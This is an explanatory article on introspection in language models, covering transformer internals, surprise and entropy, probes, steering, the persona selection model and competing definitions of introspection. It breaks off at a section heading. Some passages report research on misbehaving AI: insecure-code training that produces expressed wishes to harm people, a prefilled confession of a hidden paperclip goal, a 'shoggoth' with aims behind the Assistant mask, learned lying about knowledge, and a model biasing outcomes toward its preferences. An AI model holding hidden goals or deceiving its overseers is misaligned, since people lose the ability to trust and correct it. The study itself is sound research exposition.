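# Introspection in language models: internal states as evidence about the self

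## How a language model produces text, and in whose voice

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT run on such networks, and they often talk about themselves, for example by saying that they are unsure or that they meant one thing and not another. Researchers who study introspection in language models ask whether these statements can draw on what the network has computed or only imitate the way people talk about themselves.

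*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Transformer Circuits Thread) describes an experiment on Anthropic's Claude models. The experimenters show the model a sentence and ask for the word that comes to mind. They then fill in the reply themselves with a random word, such as "bread", so that it appears in the conversation as the model's own answer. Words that someone else places in a model's reply are called a prefill. In the next turn, the experimenters ask, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The model typically replies, correctly, that it was an accident.

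The model could reach its answer in two ways. It could reread the conversation and infer what it would probably have said, as an outsider with the same transcript might. Or it could use what it had already computed, before "bread" appeared, about the word it was going to say. It could also combine the two. Only the second way uses information that a reader of the transcript lacks, and whether that way is available depends on how the network processes text.

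### From text to the next token

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or emojis. The network then computes a conditional probability, P(next token | all tokens so far). *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes this as finding which tokens are most likely to come next if the sequence comes from the same distribution as the public text of the internet.

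Nearly all current models do this with an architecture called the transformer. It turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers (80 of them in Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta that many of the experiments use). Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

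This running vector is called the residual stream. Each layer adds to it rather than replacing it, so a late layer can still use what an early layer added, unless a layer in between has cancelled it. The numbers the network computes inside its layers while processing a token are called its activations, or internal states.

The feed-forward part of a layer processes each token position separately, while attention moves information between positions. At every layer, each position produces three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. Attention compares a position's query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the corresponding values. Because no position receives information from later ones, the activations at earlier tokens don't change when more text arrives, so the software can store their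 keys and values in a cache instead of recomputing them.

The cache makes the second way of answering possible. It holds traces of what the network computed at every layer for every earlier token, including information that never appeared in the text, and the network can read these traces when it processes later tokens. But attention in a given layer reads only that layer's keys and values, so what the last layers computed at one token is available only to the last layers at later tokens.

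At the top of the stack the network converts the vector at the latest position into a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T), with the sum running over all tokens u

T is the temperature. At T = 1 the distribution stays as the network computed it. Lower values shift probability toward the most likely tokens, and at T = 0 the most likely token is always chosen. Ordinary software outside the network then draws one token at random from the distribution and appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

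The network receives a new token in the same form whether the software sampled it or an experimenter typed it. If the preceding text is also identical, the activations are the same, apart from small rounding differences. A prefilled "bread" is therefore detectable from inside the model only if it fits badly with what the network had computed beforehand. If the experimenters happened to choose the word the model would have produced, nothing inside the model would show that they had inserted it.

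### Surprise and entropy

Two quantities measure that fit. The surprise of a token w is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

S(w) = −ln P(w)

A token with probability 0.9 has a surprise of about 0.1, one with probability 0.001 a surprise of about 6.9. The unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. Entropy is the surprise that the model should expect on average before the next token is known:

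H = −Σ P(v) ln P(v), with the sum running over all tokens v

It is zero when the model is certain and ln 10, about 2.3 nats, when ten tokens are equally likely and all others impossible.

If the next token is sampled from the model's own distribution, the average surprise equals the entropy H by definition, since each token v appears with probability P(v) and has surprise −ln P(v). *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026), a study of how models react to their own text, uses this equality. Text that the model itself sampled is on-policy. Text from any other source is off-policy, and the equality need not hold for it. If another writer draws tokens from a distribution Q, the average surprise is −Σ Q(v) ln P(v). This is often higher than H, but it can be lower, for instance when the other writer always picks the most predictable word. Sampling at a low temperature also brings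 the average surprise of the model's own text below H. The gap between surprise S and entropy H, averaged over many tokens, therefore contains information about where a text came from. To use this information, the network would have to compare each incoming token with the prediction it made one position earlier.

### Reading and changing internal states

Researchers cannot tell from a network's output whether it does anything of the sort, so they use two basic tools to look inside. The first is a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a label from the network's activations. A researcher records activations on texts with known labels, for example emotional and neutral ones, and fits the classifier to them. If it also works on new texts, the activations contain the information. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) applied probes to emotion and found that they detected it in models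 without assistant training just as well as in the instruction-tuned versions, which suggests that the encoding does not come from the later training. A probe cannot establish whether the network itself uses the information.

Researchers create a steering vector by recording a model's activations on two prompts that differ in one respect and subtracting one set from the other. In the Transformer Circuits Thread experiments, they obtained an "all caps" vector from a prompt in capitals and a control prompt. To see what the vector's direction does, researchers intervene by adding a multiple of the vector to the residual stream while the model processes unrelated text. In concept injection, they do the same and then ask the model whether it notices anything.

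The two tools can give different results. Asvin G. and Lindsey found orderly representations of both entropy and surprise in Llama-3.1-70B. Pushing the activations along the entropy representation hardly changed the model's output entropy, but pushing them towards high surprise raised it.

### Whose text the model learns from

Several stages of training set a network's weights, the fixed numbers that determine all these computations. The stages differ in whose words they use.

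Pretraining, the first and by far the broadest stage of training, produces a base model. It adjusts the network's weights so that, on average, the network assigns a higher probability to the actual next token in an enormous corpus of books, web pages, code and forum threads. All of this training text comes from others, and the network's predictions don't affect which text it receives next. Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that a network at this stage has no incentive to recognise its own output.

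Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Supervised finetuning (SFT) keeps the pretraining objective but applies it to example dialogues, usually counting only the assistant's turns toward the loss. People or other models wrote those turns, so the network learns to predict, as "its own", replies that it did not produce.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, a preferred one A and a rejected one B. It minimises

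−ln σ( β [ ln(P(A)/P₀(A)) − ln(P(B)/P₀(B)) ] )

where P₀ is the model before this stage, β a constant and σ the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In effect, training raises A relative to B, measured against where the model started. The pairs exist before training begins. Some may stem from an earlier version of the same model, but the network is not writing as it learns, and Asvin G. and Lindsey accordingly class DPO, like SFT, as off-policy.

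In reinforcement learning, the current model writes the replies it is trained on. Each reply receives a reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. The reward may come from a second model that predicts human preferences, or from a check such as whether a mathematical answer is right (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR). OLMo-3, an open model, has published checkpoints from after pretraining, SFT, DPO and RLVR, so researchers can see at which stage an ability appears.

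### Simulators and characters

A corpus written by millions of people has no single voice, so a network has to infer who is speaking to predict the text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the set of latent characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Because these characteristics persist, inferring them helps the network predict the rest of the speaker's text, which pretraining rewards.

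Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous writer Janus both set out versions of this idea in 2022, before the term became as popular as it is now. Janus called the base model a simulator and the characters it can produce simulacra. Shanahan and colleagues developed this picture using the game of twenty questions. A person asked to think of an object and keep it secret picks one and sticks to it, but they argue that a dialogue agent picks no object and only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. When the player gives up, the agent names an object that fits those answers, and if the player regenerates that reply, it may well name a different one. In their view, character works the same way, with the model maintaining a distribution of possible speakers that the conversation narrows down. They also hold that the underlying simulator has no beliefs, goals or agency, and that there is no "true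 authentic voice" behind the roles.

If that is right, the sentence "I was thinking of a violin" at the end of the game does not report an earlier state. But Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models. They concede that a hidden note to itself would be enough to commit the agent to an object, and they take no position on whether the network represents its characters internally. Post-trained models seem to behave differently. When Asvin G. and Lindsey told one to think of a food and discuss it, its topic was largely fixed before its first word.

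### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, a long post from Anthropic, extended the picture to finished assistants. They claim no originality for the core of it. Pretraining, they propose, teaches the network a distribution over personas: real people, fictional characters, robots from films. Post-training then selects and refines one of these, the Assistant, and users mostly deal with this character. Each training example, a reply y to a prompt x, works as evidence about who the Assistant is. In symbols the claim amounts to Bayes' rule:

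P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, persona) × P(persona)

What remains after training is still a distribution, so the conversation can go on shifting the character.

This accounts for some odd results. Models that learn to slip security holes into code also start, in unrelated conversations, to express a wish to harm people. Someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious, so the training shifts the Assistant towards malice. When the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the same training no longer has this broad effect, because compliance says little about character. The explanation is attractive but came after the facts, and it is rather flexible. Most people who write insecure code are merely careless, and had the malice failed to appear, one could have squared that with the theory too. *Story Imprinting*, published seven months later, is a better test. *Story Imprinting* (2026)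 finetuned models only on third-person stories about human characters, which contain no direct evidence about what kind of persona the Assistant is, and found that the characters' traits can carry over to it. There is also evidence from inside the networks. Directions in activation space that stand for traits like sycophancy are active when a base model reads about sycophantic people, and they induce the same behaviour in the Assistant. Marks and colleagues warn that current tools may be better at finding such inherited representations than new ones, which would flatter their theory. (One of the places where the Assistant differs from other characters, an "Assistant Axis" in activation space, exists in base models as well.)

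The theory implies that a character can say a great deal about itself in the first person without inspecting the network that produces it. For example, Claude has written of "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and has told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. When the researchers prefilled a Claude Opus 4 reply with the start of a confession to a secret goal, the model said the goal was making paperclips, the stock example in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training had instilled this goal.

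The paper leaves open how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. It sets out a range of views on agency, which roughly means having preferences about the future and acting to realise them. At one end, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask, has aims of its own and could drop the act. At the other end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. In between is a "router", a simple learned mechanism that chooses which persona to run and may, through those choices, pursue a goal that no persona has.

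The evidence does not decide between these views. Without chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued a request for a poem about cats as if it were part of a data file, much as a base model would, which counts against a shoggoth with steady aims. Another experiment counts against a purely predictive engine. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message, written in the user's voice, that promised a harmless task if a coin came up heads and a repugnant one if it came up tails, and let the model continue the user's sentence. It gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 variants, the post-trained model leaned towards the outcome it preferred, while its base model typically stayed near even odds. The network may have taken on the Assistant's preferences, or those preferences may affect every voice it produces. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short companion piece, adds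 that longer and more intensive post-training might make future assistants less like personas.

One of the paper's thought experiments bears directly on introspection. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, and developers train it to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's "I don't know" is then an honest statement about Bob, even though the network still contains the answer.

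## What counts as introspection

Bob may be honest when he says "I don't know", but the statement is false of the network that produces him. Researchers studying introspection in language models therefore compare a report with the network's internal states and set aside whether the character is sincere. They disagree about how a report must be connected to an internal state, so the same answer can count as introspection under one definition and guesswork under another.

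### Four criteria

In his Transformer Circuits Thread paper on Claude, Jack Lindsey counts a model's description of some aspect of its internal state as a demonstration of introspective awareness if it meets four criteria: accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation.

Accuracy means that the description is true. Models often claim knowledge they lack, deny knowledge they have, or misdescribe how they do a calculation. A description can be false even if it draws on a real internal state. For example, a model's claim to know someone's life story might depend on an internal signal for how familiar the name is. A familiar name could then trigger the claim even when the model has none of the facts.

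Grounding means that the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is right, but it uses the phrase only because it was trained to. A different kind of network would use the same phrase if developers trained it to.

Internality means that the state influences the description from inside the network, not through text the model has already produced. When researchers steer a model towards an obsession with some concept, it may write a few sentences about that concept and then remark that it seems obsessed. The remark is correct and the steering caused it, but any reader of those sentences could have made the same remark.

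Lindsey's criterion of metacognitive representation requires a model to represent the fact that it is having a thought before or while it reports that thought. Lindsey imagines an experimenter who asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it to say "love". The model begins with "I am thinking about", a natural way to answer the question, and the stimulation makes it add "love". This answer is accurate and depends on the stimulation, not on earlier text. But it fails the criterion because, until the model said "love", nothing in the network represented the fact that it was having a thought about love.

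He concedes that his experiments don't show such representations directly. Instead, he asks questions whose answers the state would not produce by itself. For example, a push towards "love" does not by itself produce a "yes" when the model is asked whether it notices any unexpected thoughts. If the model says "yes" under stimulation and "no" without it, the network must have computed something further about the push, if only that it was out of place.

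Internality is the most contested of the four. *Introspection in LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a strict version of it confines introspection to a single forward pass (one run through the layers). A network can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass, and human thought has no such limit. The objection is partly right. The cache lets a report draw on earlier computation many tokens later without inferring anything from the words in between. But longer chains of reasoning have to pass through written tokens, which makes it difficult to tell what the model knew directly from what it inferred by reading. The post treats this difficulty as a weakness of present measurements, which should not decide what introspection is.

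### A model that guesses its own temperature

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a weaker definition that allows a model to learn about itself through text. A self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process connects that state or mechanism to the report. They call the definition lightweight because it doesn't require immediacy or access that nobody else has, two traditional marks of introspection. It fits the philosopher Peter Carruthers's view that people learn about their own minds by the same kind of interpretation they apply to others.

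The definition still excludes many self-reports. Comșa and Shanahan asked one of Google's Gemini models to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it had written it. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. Its training data contains many such descriptions by human writers. Imitation explains the account far better than any causal link to the model's own processing, so Comșa and Shanahan do not count it as introspection.

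Their positive example concerns sampling temperature. When they asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. They then had it write a short sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered LOW. At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered HIGH. This counts as introspection under the causal definition because the temperature affected the sentence, and the model's reasoning about the sentence led to its report.

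*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample to the causal definition. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the reading when they wake up. The person correctly says that they have a fever. The fever caused the reading and the reading caused the report, so the causal definition counts this as introspection, even though the person has only read an instrument that anyone in the room could read.

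They therefore add a comparison with outsiders. A process counts as introspection if it yields information about the AI's internal states more reliably than any equally cheap or cheaper process open to a third party who has no special knowledge of the situation. Cost here means computation. In symbols, a self-report with reliability R and cost c counts only if

R > R(m) for every method m that the outsider could use with cost(m) ≤ c

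A report can count as introspection even if it is imperfect and an outsider could match it with a probe that takes more computation. But Gemini's judgement fails the test, because another model can read the same sentence about elephants and judge it with the same amount of computation. Hiding the sentence in a private chain of reasoning would not help, since an outsider could prompt the model for another sample and judge that.

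Song and colleagues also tested how accurate such judgements are, using four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families. They asked for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*) at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, regardless of the actual temperature. In a second study, the researchers took sentences from both ends of the temperature range and had each one judged by the model that had just written it, by the same model in a new conversation, and by the other models. Accuracy was no better than chance, and models had no advantage when judging a sentence they had just written.

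These results weaken the example under both definitions. Comșa and Shanahan also require accuracy, and a report that follows the requested style instead of the temperature is right only by luck. (They had said they were not measuring how often the model was right, and the Gemini versions they used were no longer available for a retest.) Because the outsiders also guessed at chance, the study does not include a correct self-report that an outsider can match, which is the case that would distinguish the two definitions.

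A network never receives its sampling temperature as an input, but it could in principle estimate it by subtracting the entropy of its predictions from the average surprise of the sampled tokens. The difference is positive at high temperatures and negative at low ones. A different model lacks the probabilities needed for this. If such an estimate beat other models' guesses, Song and colleagues would have to accept it as introspection, but they found no sign of one.

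### What an exact copy would know

Song and colleagues require an advantage that philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, but other people have to watch you or ask.

For a language model, it is less clear who counts as a third party. Anyone who has the weights can run an exact copy, which computes the same activations from the same text with the same amount of computation. The copy's reports about the original are therefore as reliable as the original's reports about itself. If the copy is a third party, no report can meet Song and colleagues' definition. If having the weights counts as special knowledge, reports can still meet it, but every instance that runs on those weights then has the same privileged access.

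Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, notes that the concept is hard to define precisely for systems that people can replicate. He suggests either giving the observer less computation or withholding information such as the initial weights or the order of the training data. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes another practical option, training a different model to predict the first model's responses. The result of any such test depends on which observer the experimenters choose.

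The causal definition handles the copy better because it excludes the copy's statements about the original. Those statements are accurate only because the two networks do the same computation; the original's activations don't cause them. However, Comșa and Shanahan point out that one model can take over another's conversation and continue as if it had written the earlier turns. This is partly why they asked for the elephant sentence and the judgement in a single reply, so that the same model produced both.

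Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for a test of introspection in the strong sense: privileged access and second-order computation. They state privileged access in terms of mutual information, I(a; b), which measures how much knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b. Let t be the text, h(t) the model's internal states while it processes the text, and y the correct answer to a question about those states. The test must then have

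I(t; y) low and I(h(t); y) high

so that the answer can be found in the internal states but not in the text. Taken literally, this is impossible in ordinary use. With fixed weights, the text determines the internal states and these determine the answer, so both quantities are equal. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that h(t) cannot contain more about the text than the text does. They explain that they mean information about how the text interacts with the weights. But that is hidden only from someone who lacks the weights or the computing power to use them, and so their condition, too, needs a restricted observer.

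Concept injection avoids the difficulty because the experimenters change the internal states without changing the text, so the text doesn't show whether they did. Singh and colleagues accept that this design provides privileged access by construction. Lederman and Mahowald, who had both worked on the definition with Song, also say that Lindsey's experiment demonstrates privileged access in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026).

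### Reports that bypass the state

A model's answer about itself can draw on information that outsiders lack without reporting the model's current state. Suppose researchers finetune a model to take risks. The training may also store the sentence "I am risk-seeking" as a fact, which the model retrieves when someone asks. The answer is true, but the model would keep giving it even if its tendency to take risks disappeared.

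Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, gave this problem its name. Researchers usually test whether a report depends on a state by changing the state and seeing whether the report changes. They hope for the chain

intervention → state → report

but the same observations could come from two separate effects:

intervention → state
intervention → report

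A hint in a prompt may influence a model's reasoning and independently lead the model to mention the hint. A vector for "bread" may also make a model say that it is thinking about bread only because the vector makes it talk about bread. Morris and Plunkett compare this to a person who has read that people commonly use the availability heuristic, judging how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind. The person may correctly guess that they are using the heuristic without having noticed themselves using it.

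Reports of this kind fail Lindsey's grounding criterion and the causal definition of Comșa and Shanahan, but they can pass the comparison with outsiders. Retrieving a stored fact takes almost no computation, and an observer limited to the same amount of computation may have no way to find it out. (The observer cannot be allowed to ask the model, or no report would qualify.) The comparison also excludes the person with the thermometer, whom the causal definition admits. Morris and Plunkett care about grounding because training cannot store a correct self-description for every situation, but a report that depends on the state itself could stay accurate in situations nobody foresaw.

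To rule out a bypass, experimenters need an intervention that changes the state and has no other plausible route to the report. Morris and Plunkett at first thought that only concept injection met this requirement, and only when the model was asked whether an injection had taken place, because a vector for "all caps" has no connection with the idea of being injected. After a reader's comment, they added that even this part of the experiment might not rule out a bypass. A commenter on *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* called steering a blunt and poorly understood instrument, so a "yes" might have some subtler cause than introspection.

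People can also explain their behaviour without consulting their own states. Suppose a shopper chooses the right-hand one of two identical pairs of socks because of its position, but says the wool felt softer. That report is false. If softness had decided the choice, but the shopper mentioned it only because it is a common reason for choosing socks, the report would be true but still wouldn't be evidence that the shopper had observed the decision being made. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found that people often explain their behaviour by causes that had nothing to do with it. Outside observers who guessed at the reasons did as well as the people themselves, which suggests that both groups relied on the same common beliefs. Comparing self-reports with outsiders' guesses is therefore a good way to detect explanations that anyone could have invented, but it is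 much less useful when a model's report comes from a fact that training stored in that particular model.

### First-order and second-order processes

Singh and colleagues argue that even a grounded report with privileged access need not be introspection in the strong sense. For that, they require a second-order process, one whose content concerns another state or process of the same system. Taking another state as input is not enough, because every computation in a language model operates on internal states. When a model classifies a film review as positive, for example, it uses its own internal representation of the review's sentiment, but nobody concludes that it is introspecting.

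An animal trained to call out whenever it sees red illustrates the difference. The call depends on a state of the animal's visual system and requires no inference from its earlier behaviour, so it looks like a grounded and internal report. But the animal may only be responding to a red apple, with nothing in its head that amounts to "I am seeing red". Stimulating its visual system without an apple would not show which is true, because the animal would presumably call out whether or not it represented its own seeing. Learning to hold back the call when it had reason to distrust its eyes would be stronger evidence that it did. Comparing the animal with outsiders gives an odd result. If a bystander can also see the apple, the bystander knows as much as the animal and the call is not privileged, but it becomes privileged if only the animal can see the apple, even though nothing in the animal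 has changed.

Singh and colleagues construct a similar case for language models. Steering might increase the norm, or vector length, of an internal state. A feature that responds to large norms might then directly raise the probability of the sentence "my activations were altered". The sentence would be true, and the altered state would have caused it, but the mechanism would be a detector like any other in the network. Singh and colleagues compare it to a bimetallic strip, which bends as the temperature changes. Saying that the strip represents the temperature adds little unless a larger system uses it as a stand-in for the temperature.

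Singh and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone cannot establish introspection in the strong sense, because a simple detector and a genuine monitor can produce identical reports. Researchers also have to look at the mechanism, which is possible in a network whose every computation they can record. A state that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to different kinds of abnormality, and other parts of the network should use it, for example to express more caution. Researchers should also be able to distinguish what the state supposedly represents from the cue that triggers it, such as a large norm. Singh and colleagues regard such findings as stronger evidence but not proof, and they offer no direct test for second-order computation. Philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

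The strong sense goes back to philosophers such as David Armstrong, who described introspection as an inner sense, a mechanism that monitors the mind and is distinct from ordinary perception and thought. Sydney Shoemaker denied that introspection is a sense. Geiping reviews arguments for Shoemaker's side, including that people have no separate organ for introspection and that human mental states partly consist in being monitored, which leaves no independent object to perceive. The second argument has little force for a network's activations, which exist whether or not the model reports them. Researchers can look for dedicated circuits to investigate whether a model has anything like an organ of introspection. Singh and colleagues criticize only claims of an inner sense. They grant that models could more easily meet Carruthers's weaker standard, self-knowledge by interpretation.

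Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, adopt Lindsey's criteria and do not accept that detecting an anomaly is an alternative to introspection. In their view, a model that detects a change in its own activations has introspective access to it, provided that its report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change into words. They would have reason to count the norm detector as introspective, because its report concerns the fact of the alteration and doesn't just repeat the injected concept. For Singh and colleagues, the detector is no more introspective than a bimetallic strip until someone shows that the rest of the network uses its report as information about the network's own processing.

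## How an internal state can be evidence about who is speaking

A sentence such as "I wrote that" is true or false only once we specify what "I" refers to. For a language model, "I" could refer to several things, and an internal state can be good evidence about one of them but useless as evidence about another.

### Three things "I" can mean

The word can refer to the network, meaning one architecture with one set of weights; to the Assistant, the character that post-training shapes; or to the present run, the computation that processes a single conversation from its first token to its latest. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) contrasts the network, an abstract object that appears in many conversations at once, with a self tied to one run, which exists only intermittently, when the user sends something.

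Suppose a network writes a story in a pirate's voice, and a user later pastes the story into a new conversation with the Assistant. The network wrote the story, but neither the Assistant nor the current run did. If the user instead pastes in a reply the Assistant gave yesterday, the network and the Assistant both wrote it, but the current run did not.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, ask which entity a language model's mind-like states would belong to, if it has any. They reject the hardware, because one conversation can move between data centres and one chip can process many conversations at once. Of the candidates in the earlier literature, they favour the run, which they call a virtual instance, and they propose two more views that involve the persona. *On the functional self of LLMs*, a proposal for a research programme, raises the possibility that training also produces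 a persistent set of values and tendencies that differs from the Assistant, but leaves open whether it exists. If it does, evidence about the Assistant would be an incomplete guide to how the network behaves.

Asking the model which of these it means does not settle the matter. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) finetuned five open models on short answers to questions about identity. One version of each model learned to describe itself as its weight file, another as a single running process, and others as a model family, a goal or a set of preferences. They then told the models about a second deployment with the same parameters, context, objective and preferences, and asked whether it was the model itself. Before the finetuning, fewer than 1% of responses were yes. Afterwards, the weight-file versions said yes in 70% of responses and the running-process versions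 in none. Since the original and its copy were related in the same way in every case, the answers reflected the definition in the training data rather than any observation.

Evidence must come from elsewhere, and it differs for the three senses. A text is evidence about the network if it fits these weights' predictions better than those of another network or a human writer. To tell the Assistant from another character, one can compare how well the same weights predict the text in each role. Evidence about the present run must depend on something that happened in this conversation and could have gone differently, such as a plan the network formed before replying.

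### Weighing two authors

Let x be a text, q(x) the probability that the model's own distribution gives it, and r(x) the probability that another author's distribution gives it. Bayes' rule then says how far the text should shift the odds between the two authors:

P(own | x) / P(other | x) = [P(own) / P(other)] × [q(x) / r(x)]

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which depend on everything except the words themselves. If the chat format marks a passage as the assistant's turn, for example, the prior odds favour the model, because developers and users seldom write that turn for it. The second factor is the likelihood ratio. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum over tokens:

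ln [q(x) / r(x)] = Σ [ln q(token) − ln r(token)]

Each term is the surprise the token has under r minus the surprise it has under q.

If the model wrote the text at temperature 1, the average surprise under q is the entropy of q, −Σ q(v) ln q(v). The average surprise of the same tokens under r is −Σ q(v) ln r(v). Subtracting the first from the second gives the average amount by which one token of the model's own text raises the log odds:

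Σ q(v) ln [q(v) / r(v)] = KL(q||r)

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. On the other author's text, the log odds fall by an average of KL(r||q) per token.

For a worked example, suppose that only three tokens exist and that each author's distribution stays the same throughout, with q = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and r = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Then

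KL(q||r) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.3) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.2) ≈ 0.37 nats

Ten of the model's own tokens add about 3.7 to the log odds on average. Since e^3.7 is about 40, they typically move even odds to about 40 to 1 in favour of the model. Ten of the other author's tokens typically move even odds to about 180 to 1 against it.

Individual texts vary a good deal around these values. In about 35% of cases the model produces its favourite token ten times in a row, which gives odds of 357 to 1. One less likely token lowers the odds to between 33 and 50 to 1. In about 7% of cases three or more tokens are less likely ones, and the odds favour the wrong author. A sentence or two of real text contains more than ten tokens, but the two authors may be far more alike than q and r.

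A network has access to its own distribution, q, but rarely to the other author's. In the example, the mean surprise under q is about 0.39 nats on the model's own text, equal to the entropy, and about 1.55 nats on the other author's. Surprise that keeps exceeding entropy is therefore a sign of another author, even when the network can't identify that author. Asvin G. and Lindsey have measured related differences in real models. Comparing surprise with entropy fails when the other author always chooses the first token, because the mean surprise under q is then only 0.11 nats. A network that treated low surprise as proof of authorship would wrongly attribute the text to itself. The same problem arises with a speech that the network has memorised. The full ratio avoids this mistake because the hypothesis that someone is quoting the speech predicts its words at least as well as the hypothesis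 that the network is producing them.

The same calculation works for characters if q and r come from one network in two roles. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026) took texts that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had written in various roles and compared each text's probability under the prompt for its role with its probability under the Assistant. The log ratio was near zero for a librarian or a professor, whose writing the Assistant predicts almost as well as the role's own prompt does, and large for a dragon or a pirate.

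This method cannot distinguish between two runs of the same network on the same conversation. Both runs have the same probability distribution at every token, so the divergence between them is zero, and no amount of text changes the odds of which run produced it.

### Whether activations add anything to the text

There is a simple objection to treating internal states as evidence. The network computes its activations from the text, so a person who has the text already has everything from which the activations came. Information theory has an exact version of this in the data processing inequality, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state as follows. For any function t,

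I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Computing on X cannot increase the information it carries about Y.

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved what is in effect the converse, that the network loses none of the text. In standard transformers, two different texts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. Because the network's functions are smooth, the wethe weight settings that give any two different texts the same activations form a set of measure zero. Random initial weights have zero probability of being in that set, and ordinary gradient training does not move them into it. Coarse rounding can break the guarantee, but the researchers found no two texts with the same activations in billions of comparisons on six models. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers a text from one layer's activations by trying vocabulary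 tokens at each position until the computed activations match the recorded ones. With fixed weights, then, text and activations determine each other, so the inequality becomes an equality.

Both results treat the weights as given. The recovery algorithm has to run the network at every step, so activations without weights would not be enough for it. A person who reads a conversation has the text and lacks the weights, and the activations depend on both:

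activations = f(text, weights)

For such a reader, the data processing inequality limits the information in the activations to what the text and the weights contain together, which can be much more than the text contains alone. Suppose one network predicts with q and another with r, from the example above, and both read the first token ten times. The total surprise is about 1.1 nats in the first network and 6.9 in the second. The reader sees the same ten tokens in both cases and cannot tell which network has the higher total.

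This advantage is a matter of degree, since outsiders can learn a lot about a network without seeing its internal states. Someone with thousands of its replies can train a classifier that may identify its writing very well. So even when a model correctly says "I wrote that", researchers still need to compare it with outsiders, as Song and colleagues ask.

Even a reader with the weights on disk gains nothing until a computer runs them. Xu and colleagues illustrate the general point with encryption. An intercepted message contains the enemy's plans in Shannon's sense, yet nobody can use it before decrypting it. They therefore define information relative to an observer who can use only a limited set V of prediction methods:

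I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise about Y that any method in V achieves when given X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest any of them achieves without X. Unlike Shannon's quantity, this one can increase through computation. The idea also applies inside a network. A late layer has too few steps of computation left to work out from the raw tokens how surprising a word was. But if an early layer has already computed the surprise and written it into the residual stream, the late layer can read it there.

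None of this gives the original an advantage over an exact copy, which computes the same activations. Beckmann and Butlin point out that such copying is routine. When a conversation moves to another server, the software usually reprocesses the transcript there instead of transferring the cache, and the rebuilt activations differ from the old ones only by rounding. They leave open whether this creates a new run or reconstructs the old one. Copying doesn't affect statements about the network, because the copy is the same network. But a statement meant to distinguish the present run from another with the same transcript cannot rest on anything that the text and weights together determine.

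### Intentions, knowledge and disturbances

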